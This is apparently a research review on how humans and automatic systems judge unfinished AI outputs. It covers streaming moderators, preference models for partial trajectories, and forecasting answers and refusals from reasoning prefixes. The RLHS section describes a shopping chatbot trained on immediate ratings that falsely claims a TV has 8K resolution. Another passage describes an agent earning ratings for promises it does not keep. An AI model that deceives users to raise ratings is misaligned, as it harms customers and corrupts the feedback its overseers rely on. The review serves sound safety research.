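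| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | 0.14 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% | 0.13 |
| English | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | 0.13 |
| English | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% | 0.32 |

When translators judged the meaning of single sentences, they had no statistically significant preference between the human and machine translations. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. Only two raters judged the sentences for meaning, while four judged the articles. The extra raters don't explain the shift, because the same two people favoured the machine in 50% of their choices for sentences and 36% for articles.

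A rater who saw only one sentence could not notice inconsistencies between sentences. In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places.

On the question about meaning, agreement between raters (kappa) was almost identical for sentences and articles, even though the overall preference changed. A researcher who had checked only agreement would have found no reason to show the raters more text.

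*Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021) examined how context affects agreement among translators. The translators first gave each whole document a single score. Their agreement was poor, and on one of the two test sets some kappa values were negative. On the other set, they agreed that every document contained at least one error, so their answers to "Is there an error?" were useless for comparing documents.

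Castilho then had eight translators score individual sentences, either in isolation or with the full text available. Agreement was now similar in the two conditions. Fleiss' kappa for how well a translation conveyed the meaning was 0.32 without context and 0.29 with it on one test set, and 0.24 and 0.22 on the other. The translators nevertheless found problems easier to recognise with the full text and felt more confident. A separate article, *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021), treats the misjudgment of sentences out of context as a different issue from agreement.

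A later study, *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level* (2021), found clearer benefits from showing raters the entire document on one screen. These raters assessed both sentences and documents better and agreed more on the document scores, but they took considerably longer.

The comparison with unfinished responses is imperfect, because a rater who sees a random sentence lacks the text on both sides of it. Someone reading a prefix has everything that came before, and would notice the app's second name as soon as it appeared. The translation studies therefore show that missing context can change an overall judgment, but they don't show how much a missing ending matters.

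### Streaming moderation

Chatbots usually display a response while the model is still writing it. If an automatic moderator checks only the finished response, the user may already have read something harmful, unless the chatbot makes the user wait until the check is complete. Streaming moderation avoids both problems by checking the text as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

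Developers often train streaming moderators on labels that mark where harmful content occurs. They usually generate these labels automatically instead of asking people to judge prefixes. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 responses used to train the Streaming Content Monitor. Each response has an overall label of harmful or benign. An AI model with access to the whole response divided it into sentences and marked the harmful ones. The researchers then used a simple rule to label the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence as harmful and the remaining words as benign.

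Under this rule, if the AI model marks "Send her a fake login page" as harmful, "send" and "page" receive the same label as "fake". Yet someone who had read only as far as "send" would have no reason to object, so the label on that word depends on the text after it.

Li and colleagues had tried two other labelling methods, inspected the results by hand and found neither reliable enough. They then trained a monitor on each of the three sets of labels and compared how well the monitors classified responses as harmful or benign. The average F1 score was 97.9% with the grammatical rule, compared with 92.8% and 89.9% for the alternatives. This is good evidence that the rule helps to train a monitor, but it isn't evidence that people would apply the same labels to the same words, with or without the rest of the response.

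The finished monitor reached an F1 score above 95% after seeing, on average, only 18% of a response's tokens. Many responses would already have contained harmful words by that point, because such words were spread fairly evenly through the responses in FineHarm. The monitor also saw the user's request, and almost all the harmful responses answered harmful requests. A guess based on the request alone would have been right for about 79% of the dataset. The monitor's score therefore doesn't mean that openings usually reveal harm that is still to come.

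The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of another family of moderation models use sampled continuations to find where a response becomes unsafe. Several language models continue the response from each prefix, and a classifier checks the continuations. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, another AI model judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what follows. The response is considered unsafe from the first token at which the prefix fails both checks. The developers chose the 85% threshold because it matched human safety annotations well in pilot experiments, but the report does not specify whether those annotators had read prefixes or whole responses.

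*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) trains a moderator, StreamGuard, to forecast harm instead. In the paper's example, a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no dangerous instructions yet, so a system that looks for existing harm may let it continue. StreamGuard should give it a high score if its likely continuations are harmful. Its training targets are also automatic, since language models write the continuations and a classifier scores them.

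Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe responses, and it intervened in time on 92.6% of them. The test data mark the sentence where each response becomes unsafe, but not the exact word, so an intervention counted as timely if it came by the end of that sentence. In 91% of the responses, that was the first sentence. The result therefore provides little evidence about responses that begin innocently and turn harmful later, which a human reader would find hardest to judge from the opening.

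Some developers avoid the labelling problem. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, presents a streaming moderator that needs no token-level labels. But better automatic methods would not show how people judge the same prefixes. To find out, researchers could cut responses at the points where a monitor would stop them and ask one group of people whether the text so far is harmful. A second group would judge the complete responses, and some of its members would repeat the task later to measure how often people change their minds even when they see the whole response.

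## Do people rate the part they have seen or the future they expect?

People seem to rate both the part they have seen and the future they expect, and a single rating doesn't show how much each counts. For example, if a booking agent has bought the right flight but will go over budget on the hotel, one reviewer may rate it highly for the flight, another may rate it poorly for the expected overspending, and a third may rate the decision to buy the flight before looking at hotels. All three have read the same partial output and may agree on every fact about it.

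A colleague could ask these reviewers what they meant, but a program that learns from their ratings has to rely on an assumption about it. If that assumption is wrong, the program may learn something the reviewers didn't intend.

### Learning from short clips

The problem goes back to an early method for training AI systems on human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared pairs of clips of the system's behaviour. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. A reward model learned from their choices to assign a number, called a reward, to each moment of behaviour. The system then practised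 collecting as much reward as possible.

To work back from choices to rewards, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to choose the clip with the larger total:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

R_A and R_B are the sums of the rewards within each clip. Equal sums give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 1 gives the clip with the higher sum a 73% chance. The formula leaves out the situation in which a clip began and whatever happens after it ends. The clips usually began in different situations, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret.

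Some of their results suggest that people looked beyond the clip. In the racing game Enduro, contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing another car. The system that learned from their choices outperformed a standard one trained on the game's real score, because random driving seldom leads to a successful pass. But in Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human choices, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

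*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites an experiment with simulated robots as a sign that people's choices reflect the rewards they anticipate. After 1,400 comparisons between clips, robots trained on learned rewards did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned rewards gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high rewards. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the comparisons came from a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true reward. Any anticipation must therefore have come from the learning method.

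### Three models of a choice

Researchers call the sum of the rewards within a fragment its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the fragment falls short of the best possible decisions. Marklund and Van Roy propose bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's estimate of what will follow. For a fragment with rewards r₁ to r_T:

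Partial return = r₁ + … + r_T

Regret = V*(start) − [r₁ + … + r_T + V*(end)]

Bootstrapped return = r₁ + … + r_T + V(end)

V* is the total reward from a given situation onwards under the best possible behaviour. V is the total the rater expects, which may be wrong. Any of the three scores can replace R in the formula for choices, with a minus sign for regret because less regret is better.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. Suppose car A starts out safe and touches nothing, but by the end of the clip it is heading for a crash that carries a penalty of 10. Car B starts in danger, and its driver avoids a crash but gets a scrape with a penalty of 1, the best possible result from that start.

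| | Value at start | Reward in clip | Value at end | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Car B | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If people judge by partial return, 73% of them should choose car A, but if they judge by regret or bootstrapped return, more than 99.9% should choose car B.

Regret and bootstrapped return can also disagree. Suppose car C starts an instant before an unavoidable crash, which carries a reward of −10. The driver brakes perfectly, and nothing further goes wrong. The car's bootstrapped return is −10, the same as car A's, but its regret is 0 because nobody could have done better. Luck also affects the two measures differently. The regret formula above applies when actions have predictable results. When chance plays a part, regret is calculated by comparing each action's average result with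 that of the best action available. Buying a lottery ticket therefore adds to regret even if the ticket wins, while a win raises the bootstrapped return.

The same ambiguity arises with text. Suppose two solutions to the integral of x·eˣ both stop after one step. The first integrates by parts neatly and correctly, but it splits the product the wrong way round, leaving a harder integral than the original. The second repeats itself and introduces an unnecessary symbol, but its split leaves only the integral of eˣ. A rater who judges what is on the page may prefer the first solution, while one who considers what comes next will prefer the second.

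When two prefixes answer the same request, V*(start) is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. Regret and bootstrapped return then rank the prefixes identically, provided that chance plays no part and the rater's expectations are accurate. The open questions are whether raters consider the future at all and, if so, whose continuation they have in mind. Regret assumes the best possible continuation. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that raters may not know what that is. In their model, raters add up the reward so far and estimate how the system they are watching will continue, with an error that stays within a fixed limit. The two accounts differ when, for example, a weak system begins a proof with a good idea that an expert could finish but the system probably can't. The prefix then has a high value under regret and a low value under the *SP3O* model.

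### Which model fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After driving the van, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

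They then measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to, using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. This means that partial return gave the choices people actually made a probability of roughly 54% and regret gave them roughly 57%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Regret predicts better, but neither model comes close to predicting individual choices.

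In a second, more direct analysis, Knox and colleagues took pairs of routes with the same difference in partial return and found that the van's change in prospects still influenced the choice, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Participants were therefore responding to where the van started and ended, as well as to what it earned on the way.

The experiment can't show whether participants were judging the van's decisions or its prospects. The van always went where the driver steered it, so a bad decision always worsened its prospects by the same amount. Participants also knew the exact value of everything on the map. Someone who reads half of a proof doesn't have values like these, and may give the future less weight or predict it badly.

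### Can instructions change what people rate?

A developer who wants people to rate only the part they have seen could try asking them to. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same delivery game to test whether they could steer people towards a chosen preference model. They randomly assigned participants to be steered towards partial return, to be steered towards regret, or to be in a control group.

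In one experiment, researchers displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen without telling participants to use it. This tested the principle rather than a practical method, since a developer who could calculate these numbers wouldn't need the ratings. In another experiment, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two measures, let them practise with feedback and changed the question to match that measure. In a follow-up, they repeated the training but then had participants judge a spaceship game with different rewards.

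The simplest method changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| What changed | People per group | Target | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on screen | 39 to 43 | Partial return or regret | Significant towards both |
| Training, same game | 10 | Partial return or regret | Significant towards both |
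| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return or regret | Significant towards partial return only |
| Question wording | 9 | Partial return or regret | Small; significant towards partial return only |
| Question wording, game with chance | 10 | Regret or change in expected return | Not significant towards either |

The control groups' choices already tended to follow regret, which left less room to move them further in that direction. In the spaceship game, the control group followed regret more closely than the group trained on partial return followed partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that calculating regret tired people out before they reached the new game, and those participants reported more trouble focusing.

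The last row of the table comes from the only experiment that could separate good decisions from good prospects. The researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, so a sensible choice could end badly. To make people think about prospects, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question was meant to move choices towards change in expected return, which is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting point. Choices did not move significantly towards that target, but they did move significantly towards regret.

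These results suggest that a few words can shift people's judgments towards the visible part of a fragment but won't reliably limit them to it. The evidence on wording is limited, with nine or ten people per group. The significance tests compare individual choices, and choices by the same person are not independent, so the results are probably less certain than the tests indicate.

### What a learner gets wrong

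Marklund and Van Roy use chess to show what happens when people consider what will follow a fragment of play but the learner assumes that they don't. Someone whose only goal is to win will often prefer a fragment that captures the opponent's queen, because the capture makes a win more likely. A learner that assumes partial return has to attribute this preference to something inside the fragment. It may infer that capturing queens is a goal in itself, and later give up a winning position to capture one.

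This can happen even when the rater isn't mistaken. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a situation worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a situation worth −1. Their bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so a well-informed rater will usually choose the first. A learner trained on enough pairs like this one will wrongly infer that the first action earns more.

A learner that assumes people rate by regret has a different weakness, because it also assumes the rater's beliefs about the world are correct. In another of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will re-enter on the right, so the person favours moving left. If the learner's model of the grid has no such shortcut, and the learner assumes the person's beliefs match that model, it will infer that the left edge contains something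 valuable.

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the same choice to the person's expectations, and so recover their real goal. It also works for people who ignore the future, since it can set their expectations to zero. But it has more to learn. Marklund and Van Roy simulated raters who followed the bootstrapped return model exactly on a grid of 25 squares, and the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to estimate the rewards with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both fragments ended on the same square, because the expectations then cancelled out. Developers can seldom arrange this for text, because different openings leave a language model in different positions.

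In some settings the wrong assumption does little damage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines learners that assume choices follow partial return when they follow regret. Such a learner treats each action's shortfall from the best action as a reward. If it estimates the shortfalls perfectly, the best actions all score 0, everything else scores less, and the best behaviour stays the same. The learner also learns faster, because each reward already reflects an action's long-term consequences.

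Small errors can still cause problems when a task has no fixed length. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between fragments of equal length, so the learner can't work out from people's choices where zero is. If it sets the rewards slightly too high, the system can gain by going round in circles for ever, and if it sets them too low, by ending the task as soon as possible. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations with artificial preferences. In 75 of them, treating the shortfalls as rewards gave different performance from choosing the action with the smallest shortfall. In 73 of those 75, a bias towards or against finishing predicted whether the change helped or hurt.

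Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a related problem with people. Their training made participants' choices follow partial return more closely, but a learner that assumed partial return did worse with those choices than with the control group's. They attribute this to the limits on what partial return can reveal about rewards, so training people to fit a preference model doesn't help much if the model leaves out information the learner needs.

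The choice between partial return and regret has mattered less for ordinary chatbots, because developers have usually collected preferences between complete responses and treated each response as a single action with no future. Knox and colleagues show that the training procedure is then the same under either assumption. The choice becomes important when people rate parts of a long conversation or of an agent's task, or when developers train on labels for individual steps.

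### When the output shapes the forecast

If raters count the future they expect, a system can earn a better rating by raising their expectations, even if the outcome is no better. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary training on human feedback encourages this. In their main example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping chatbot claims that the cheapest one has it, although the chatbot's information doesn't specify the resolution. The customer buys it and rates the conversation highly before discovering that the claim is false, so training on that rating rewards the false claim.

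Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two definitions. Let EU(s, z) be the benefit a user can expect if the world is in state s and the user acts on state of mind z:

Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a separate model of the world

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what the user buys. In the foresight value, it also determines how good the purchase seems. A chatbot that misleads the user can therefore raise the foresight value while lowering the user's actual benefit. The hindsight value uses evidence about the purchase from a source the conversation can't influence.

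Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a language model to simulate what happens after the user acts, and collects feedback only then. During training, the same model also played the customers and supplied the ratings. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

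| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Regret here has its everyday meaning and is measured by whether buyers kept or returned their purchase. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable item, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable item, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost the same. Their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with true utility.

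The participants had read complete conversations, not unfinished outputs. But someone rating a prefix is in a similar position, because the text they are judging is also their main evidence about what will follow. If the booking agent writes "I will compare hotel prices before I pay", a rater may expect a better result and give a higher score. Training on that score would reward the promise even if the agent didn't keep it.

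The hindsight in this method is itself a forecast by a language model, which can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by distorting them. They also tried a weaker simulator, the small model behind the chatbot itself, and it kept most of the benefit. On the same scale of true utility, a chatbot trained with one common method scored −0.71 with immediate feedback, 0.18 with the large simulator and 0.12 with the small one.

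The reply addresses the worry about manipulation better than the one about accuracy. A simulator that is always wrong in the same direction would still train the chatbot toward the wrong behavior, even if nobody could exploit it. Shopping is also an easy case, since the simulator only has to indicate whether a product has a certain feature. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need something more elaborate. Their check on the simulated customers is also limited. The language model agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios they tried, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

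Hindsight also corrects people's judgments only for the outcomes it reveals. In one case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on simulated hindsight said that only the $950 dishwasher met the requirement, although a $770 one did too. The $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, so feedback that covered only the purchased item would not have penalized the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper one.

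## Can people tell where an output is heading?

People who judge an unfinished output by its foresight value, the benefit they expect from it, need to predict how it will end. The few experiments on this suggest that people predict somewhat better than chance after reading all of a model's reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested people on early prefixes, although researchers have tested language models and classifiers trained on a model's internal activations this way.

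### How predictable an ending can be

Even a perfect forecaster can't always be right, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prefix can end in different ways. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) estimated a prefix's probability of success by sampling 50 continuations after every step of more than 5,000 mathematical solutions. The researchers counted how often the model reached the correct answer, or the same answer as the original solution. With 50 samples, an estimate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

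A single step can change p a great deal. In one geometry solution that ended in the correct answer, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first time, it reviewed the problem setup, and its chance of reaching that answer stayed the same. The second time, it found a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. Just before that second check, even a careful reader could have predicted little better than chance whether the model would reach that answer.

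If a prefix leads to success with probability p, a forecaster who must predict success or failure does best by choosing the likelier outcome, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). For three prefixes with p equal to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, the highest expected accuracies are 50%, 70% and 95%, which average 72%. A forecaster who scores 70% on prefixes like these has done almost as well as possible, but the same score would be poor if every p were close to 0 or 1.

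Researchers learn more if they ask for a probability. Suppose a reader gives a forecast f, and the researchers score it by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, the score will be:

Expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), is unavoidable, and the second, the squared difference between the reader's estimate and p, is the reader's own error. If p is 0.7 and the reader says 0.9, the total is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, so most of it is unavoidable. None of the human studies below estimated p, so their results can't separate the two terms.

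The limit on predicting an outcome depends on the model as well as the task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) studied this with AgentClinic, a test in which a model interviews a simulated patient, can order tests and then gives a diagnosis. The researchers removed the diagnosis from 200 records per model and had the same model make a new one ten times. For three models, 17–34% of the records were ambiguous, meaning that between 20% and 80% of the new diagnoses were correct. For a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, only 3% were ambiguous. The researchers had chosen cases that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the outcomes of ordinary cases are probably easier to predict.

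Gill and colleagues also calculated the highest AUROC that any forecaster could reach from these records. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The highest possible AUROC was 0.89–0.95 for the three models and 0.99 for the newer one.

A forecaster can also appear skilled just by recognising hard tasks. If an agent completes 90% of refunds and 20% of flight changes, someone who looks only at the type of request can predict most outcomes correctly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

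Automatic forecasters can pass this stricter test. Across three sets of agent tasks, the best classifiers that Gill and colleagues trained on individual tasks separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77–0.95. These classifiers used nearly complete records and were trained on about 33 labelled runs of each task, which a human reviewer would rarely have. The researchers also built a forecaster for partial runs and used it to end training runs early on customer-service tasks, which cut computation by up to 47% and produced an agent that performed about as well as one trained in the usual way. Partial records therefore contain useful signs of the outcome, at least for a program trained on other attempts at the same task.

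### Endings that are settled early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) cut off the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at many points and tested three ways of predicting which of four options each model would finally choose. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The second was to make the model answer immediately. The third was a text monitor, a separate language model that read the reasoning so far and named an option only if the reasoning had indicated one.

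On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of mostly recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance. They then improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a moderate gap between them remained for GPT-OSS.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the difference. One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model went through all four options three times, although the probe had given the model's eventual answer a probability above 90% from the first step. The other question was about Python 3, and the model at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it addressed the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. A reader who stopped at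 step 37 would have had good reason to predict the wrong option.

On recall questions, where the monitor was slow to predict the answer, people may not need to read as far. The monitor's instructions were to make no prediction if the text was insufficient, which discouraged it from working out the answer itself. Someone who knows the answer to a history question can guess, before reading any of the reasoning, that a capable model will choose it.

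In mathematics, a reader can often predict a right answer early but may not be able to foresee a particular mistake, because errors tend to develop along the way. Du and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was more likely than not to succeed at every step in 24% of its solutions, and in 61% when it used its longer thinking mode. It was committed to its eventual wrong answer from the first step in only 12% of wrong solutions with the thinking mode and at most 3% without it.

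*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a simpler test, in which models had to answer after only part of their reasoning. They still solved over 90% of the problems they had originally solved when given the first three-quarters of their reasoning, and about 75% when given the first half.

Refusals seem to be settled especially early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open models harmful and harmless requests. For each request, they sampled eight pieces of reasoning, cut each at several points and sampled eight responses from every prefix. They measured unpredictability as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of responses that refuse. This is 0 when all or none of the responses refuse and 1 when half do.

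After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 for every model. Even allowing for the small samples, someone who knew each prefix's refusal rate could therefore predict the response at least 88% of the time. The researchers may have made the models respond as soon as their reasoning was cut, in which case more thinking might have changed some responses. But 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, got the same majority result with and without thinking.

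A person reading a model's reasoning could easily misjudge where its response is heading. Ri and colleagues had language models label each sentence of reasoning as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the pieces of reasoning swung from one side to the other at least once. About three-quarters of these swings came when at least 95% of the sampled responses already went the same way. For example, a model might write "This could hurt someone, so I should decline" when it was almost certain to comply. The few swings that had a statistically significant effect usually moved the response in the direction the text suggested.

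Hesitation was more informative in the multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation about half as often per step when the probe was highly confident throughout. A reader who sees "Wait, let me reconsider" therefore has some reason to think the answer is still open, but the same words may be much weaker evidence when the model is considering a harmful request.

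### Predicting a response from the reasoning

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) reports the most direct test of human forecasts. Readers saw a harmful request and all of a model's reasoning about it, but not its response, and predicted whether the response would be safe (usually a refusal) or unsafe. An automatic evaluator then classified the actual response. Developers had trained these open models further on mathematics and science, which tends to weaken refusals.

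Seven computer science graduate students at Brown University who worked with language models judged 60 items. One group first received 100 labelled examples, and the other had only the instructions.

| Readers | F1 | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| With 100 labelled examples | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

Most of the responses were probably unsafe, so a reader could have scored well by always predicting "unsafe". Chan and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 items were safe, but their baseline for one of the main sets of requests implies that about 27% of the responses were. If the test items had the same balance, always predicting "unsafe" would have been right 73% of the time. The readers without examples were right 78% of the time, a difference of only about three items out of 60.

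F1 is more favourable to the readers because it measures how well they identified the less common safe responses. Always predicting "unsafe" would score 0, and guessing at random in the right proportions would score about 0.27. The average scores for readers without examples correspond to about nine correctly identified safe responses and 13 mistakes. If 16 of the 60 responses were safe, these readers found a little over half of them. They had clearly learned something from the reasoning, but not enough to make their predictions reliable.

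The students found no dependable cue. Some relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", but noticed that neither was consistently related to the response. In interviews, several said that a model could flag a request as harmful and then answer it anyway. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that this happens because what a model writes about refusing often has no effect on whether it refuses.

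The results don't show that examples make people worse at this task. The difference in F1 was small compared with the variation between readers, and one of the two groups had at most three members. The students also used the examples differently. One spent over an hour on them without finding a strategy, while another found them intuitive and never returned to them. One student estimated that studying all 100 properly would take at least 12 hours, and another estimated 20. The lower kappa may mean that the examples led people to adopt different rules, but the groups are too small to be sure.

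A probe trained on the same 100 examples had a higher F1 on the 60 items than either group of students or GPT-4.1, which read the same text as the students. In a larger test on one set of requests, the probe scored 0.69 and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.52. The model's activations evidently contained information about the response that the students and language models did not get from the text. Some of that information may still have been in the text, and they may have missed it.

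Chan and colleagues also tested the probe on early prefixes. Its F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 before any reasoning to 0.75–0.80 when the reasoning was complete. In a second test, they trained probes to predict a response that came 50 sentences later. The F1 was 0.50–0.60 with 30 to 40 sentences as input and 0.35–0.40 with five or fewer. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning.

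This seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' finding that probes could predict refusals from the first token of the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. But the two teams used different models and measures, and Ri and colleagues had much more training data. When safe responses are rare, a few false alarms can lower F1 considerably while barely changing AUROC.

The students read all of the reasoning and were missing only the response, so the study did not test them on early prefixes. Someone judging an earlier prefix would have less information, but might not do much worse if the response is usually settled by then and the later text is often misleading. The study also used only one response for each item, so some of the students' mistakes may have been due to chance.

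### Identifying the sentence that made a difference

A reader might predict an ending correctly without understanding how the model will get there. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested one part of that understanding. Participants read reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B about 15 grade-school mathematics problems, up to a highlighted target sentence. They had to choose, from four marked earlier sentences, the one whose removal would make the model write a substantially different target sentence.

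To find the right answers, the researchers removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate the target sentence. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, and the researchers used only clear cases. Participants also saw the beginning of the new sentence as a hint.

The 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and could earn a bonus for a high score. They all answered the same 50 questions, spending an average of 52 seconds per question. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science or technology, experience with AI and more time per question made no significant difference to their scores.

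Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen's. The below-chance score on Qwen's reasoning suggests that some wrong options were more attractive than the right one. It also shows that the overall 29% depends heavily on which questions the researchers happened to use.

Pooling people's answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. The body of the paper puts the accuracy of these majority choices at 40%. The abstract puts it at 42%, which can't be right for 25 questions, because 10 correct answers make 40% and 11 make 44%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 23% to 59%, so this result alone doesn't show that majorities do better than guessing.

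Removing one sentence may not be a fair test of understanding, because some of the correct answers would surprise almost anyone. In one problem, the model had calculated that 16 glasses would cost $64, and the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" The correct option was the opening of the reasoning, "Okay, let's see." Without those words, the model stated the total instead of questioning it. Most participants chose a sentence in which the model worked out the price of a discounted glass, which was at least relevant to the calculation.

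The researchers had the models always choose the most likely next word, which makes the results repeatable but can exaggerate small effects. If "Wait" has a 41% chance of coming next and "Therefore" has 40%, removing an unimportant sentence could reverse their order. That sentence would then count as influential, even though the two words were about equally likely with or without it.

The method can also miss sentences that matter. If the reasoning mentions a fact twice, removing either mention may change nothing because the model can use the other. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence calculated Charleston's flock as 4 × 20. Most participants chose a sentence saying that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the correct option was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Although the calculation requires both facts, the ratio appeared again just before the target. The participants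 had identified a logical premise, while the test measured how sensitive the model's wording was to each sentence.

Levy and colleagues have a good reply if the question is whether people can use the text to explain a model's behaviour. An explanation should identify what influenced the model, even if that was a phrase with no logical content, and their participants mostly couldn't do this. But the result doesn't show that people fail to follow the mathematics or can't predict the answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, so someone who always expected the right answer would have made perfect forecasts even while doing poorly on this test.

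An older experiment has a similar limitation. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that people were worse than even relatively small language models at guessing the next token of a web text. The experiment did not test whether people could predict how the text would end. They may be able to do that without predicting each token, just as someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner may guess few of the moves and still be almost certain who will win.

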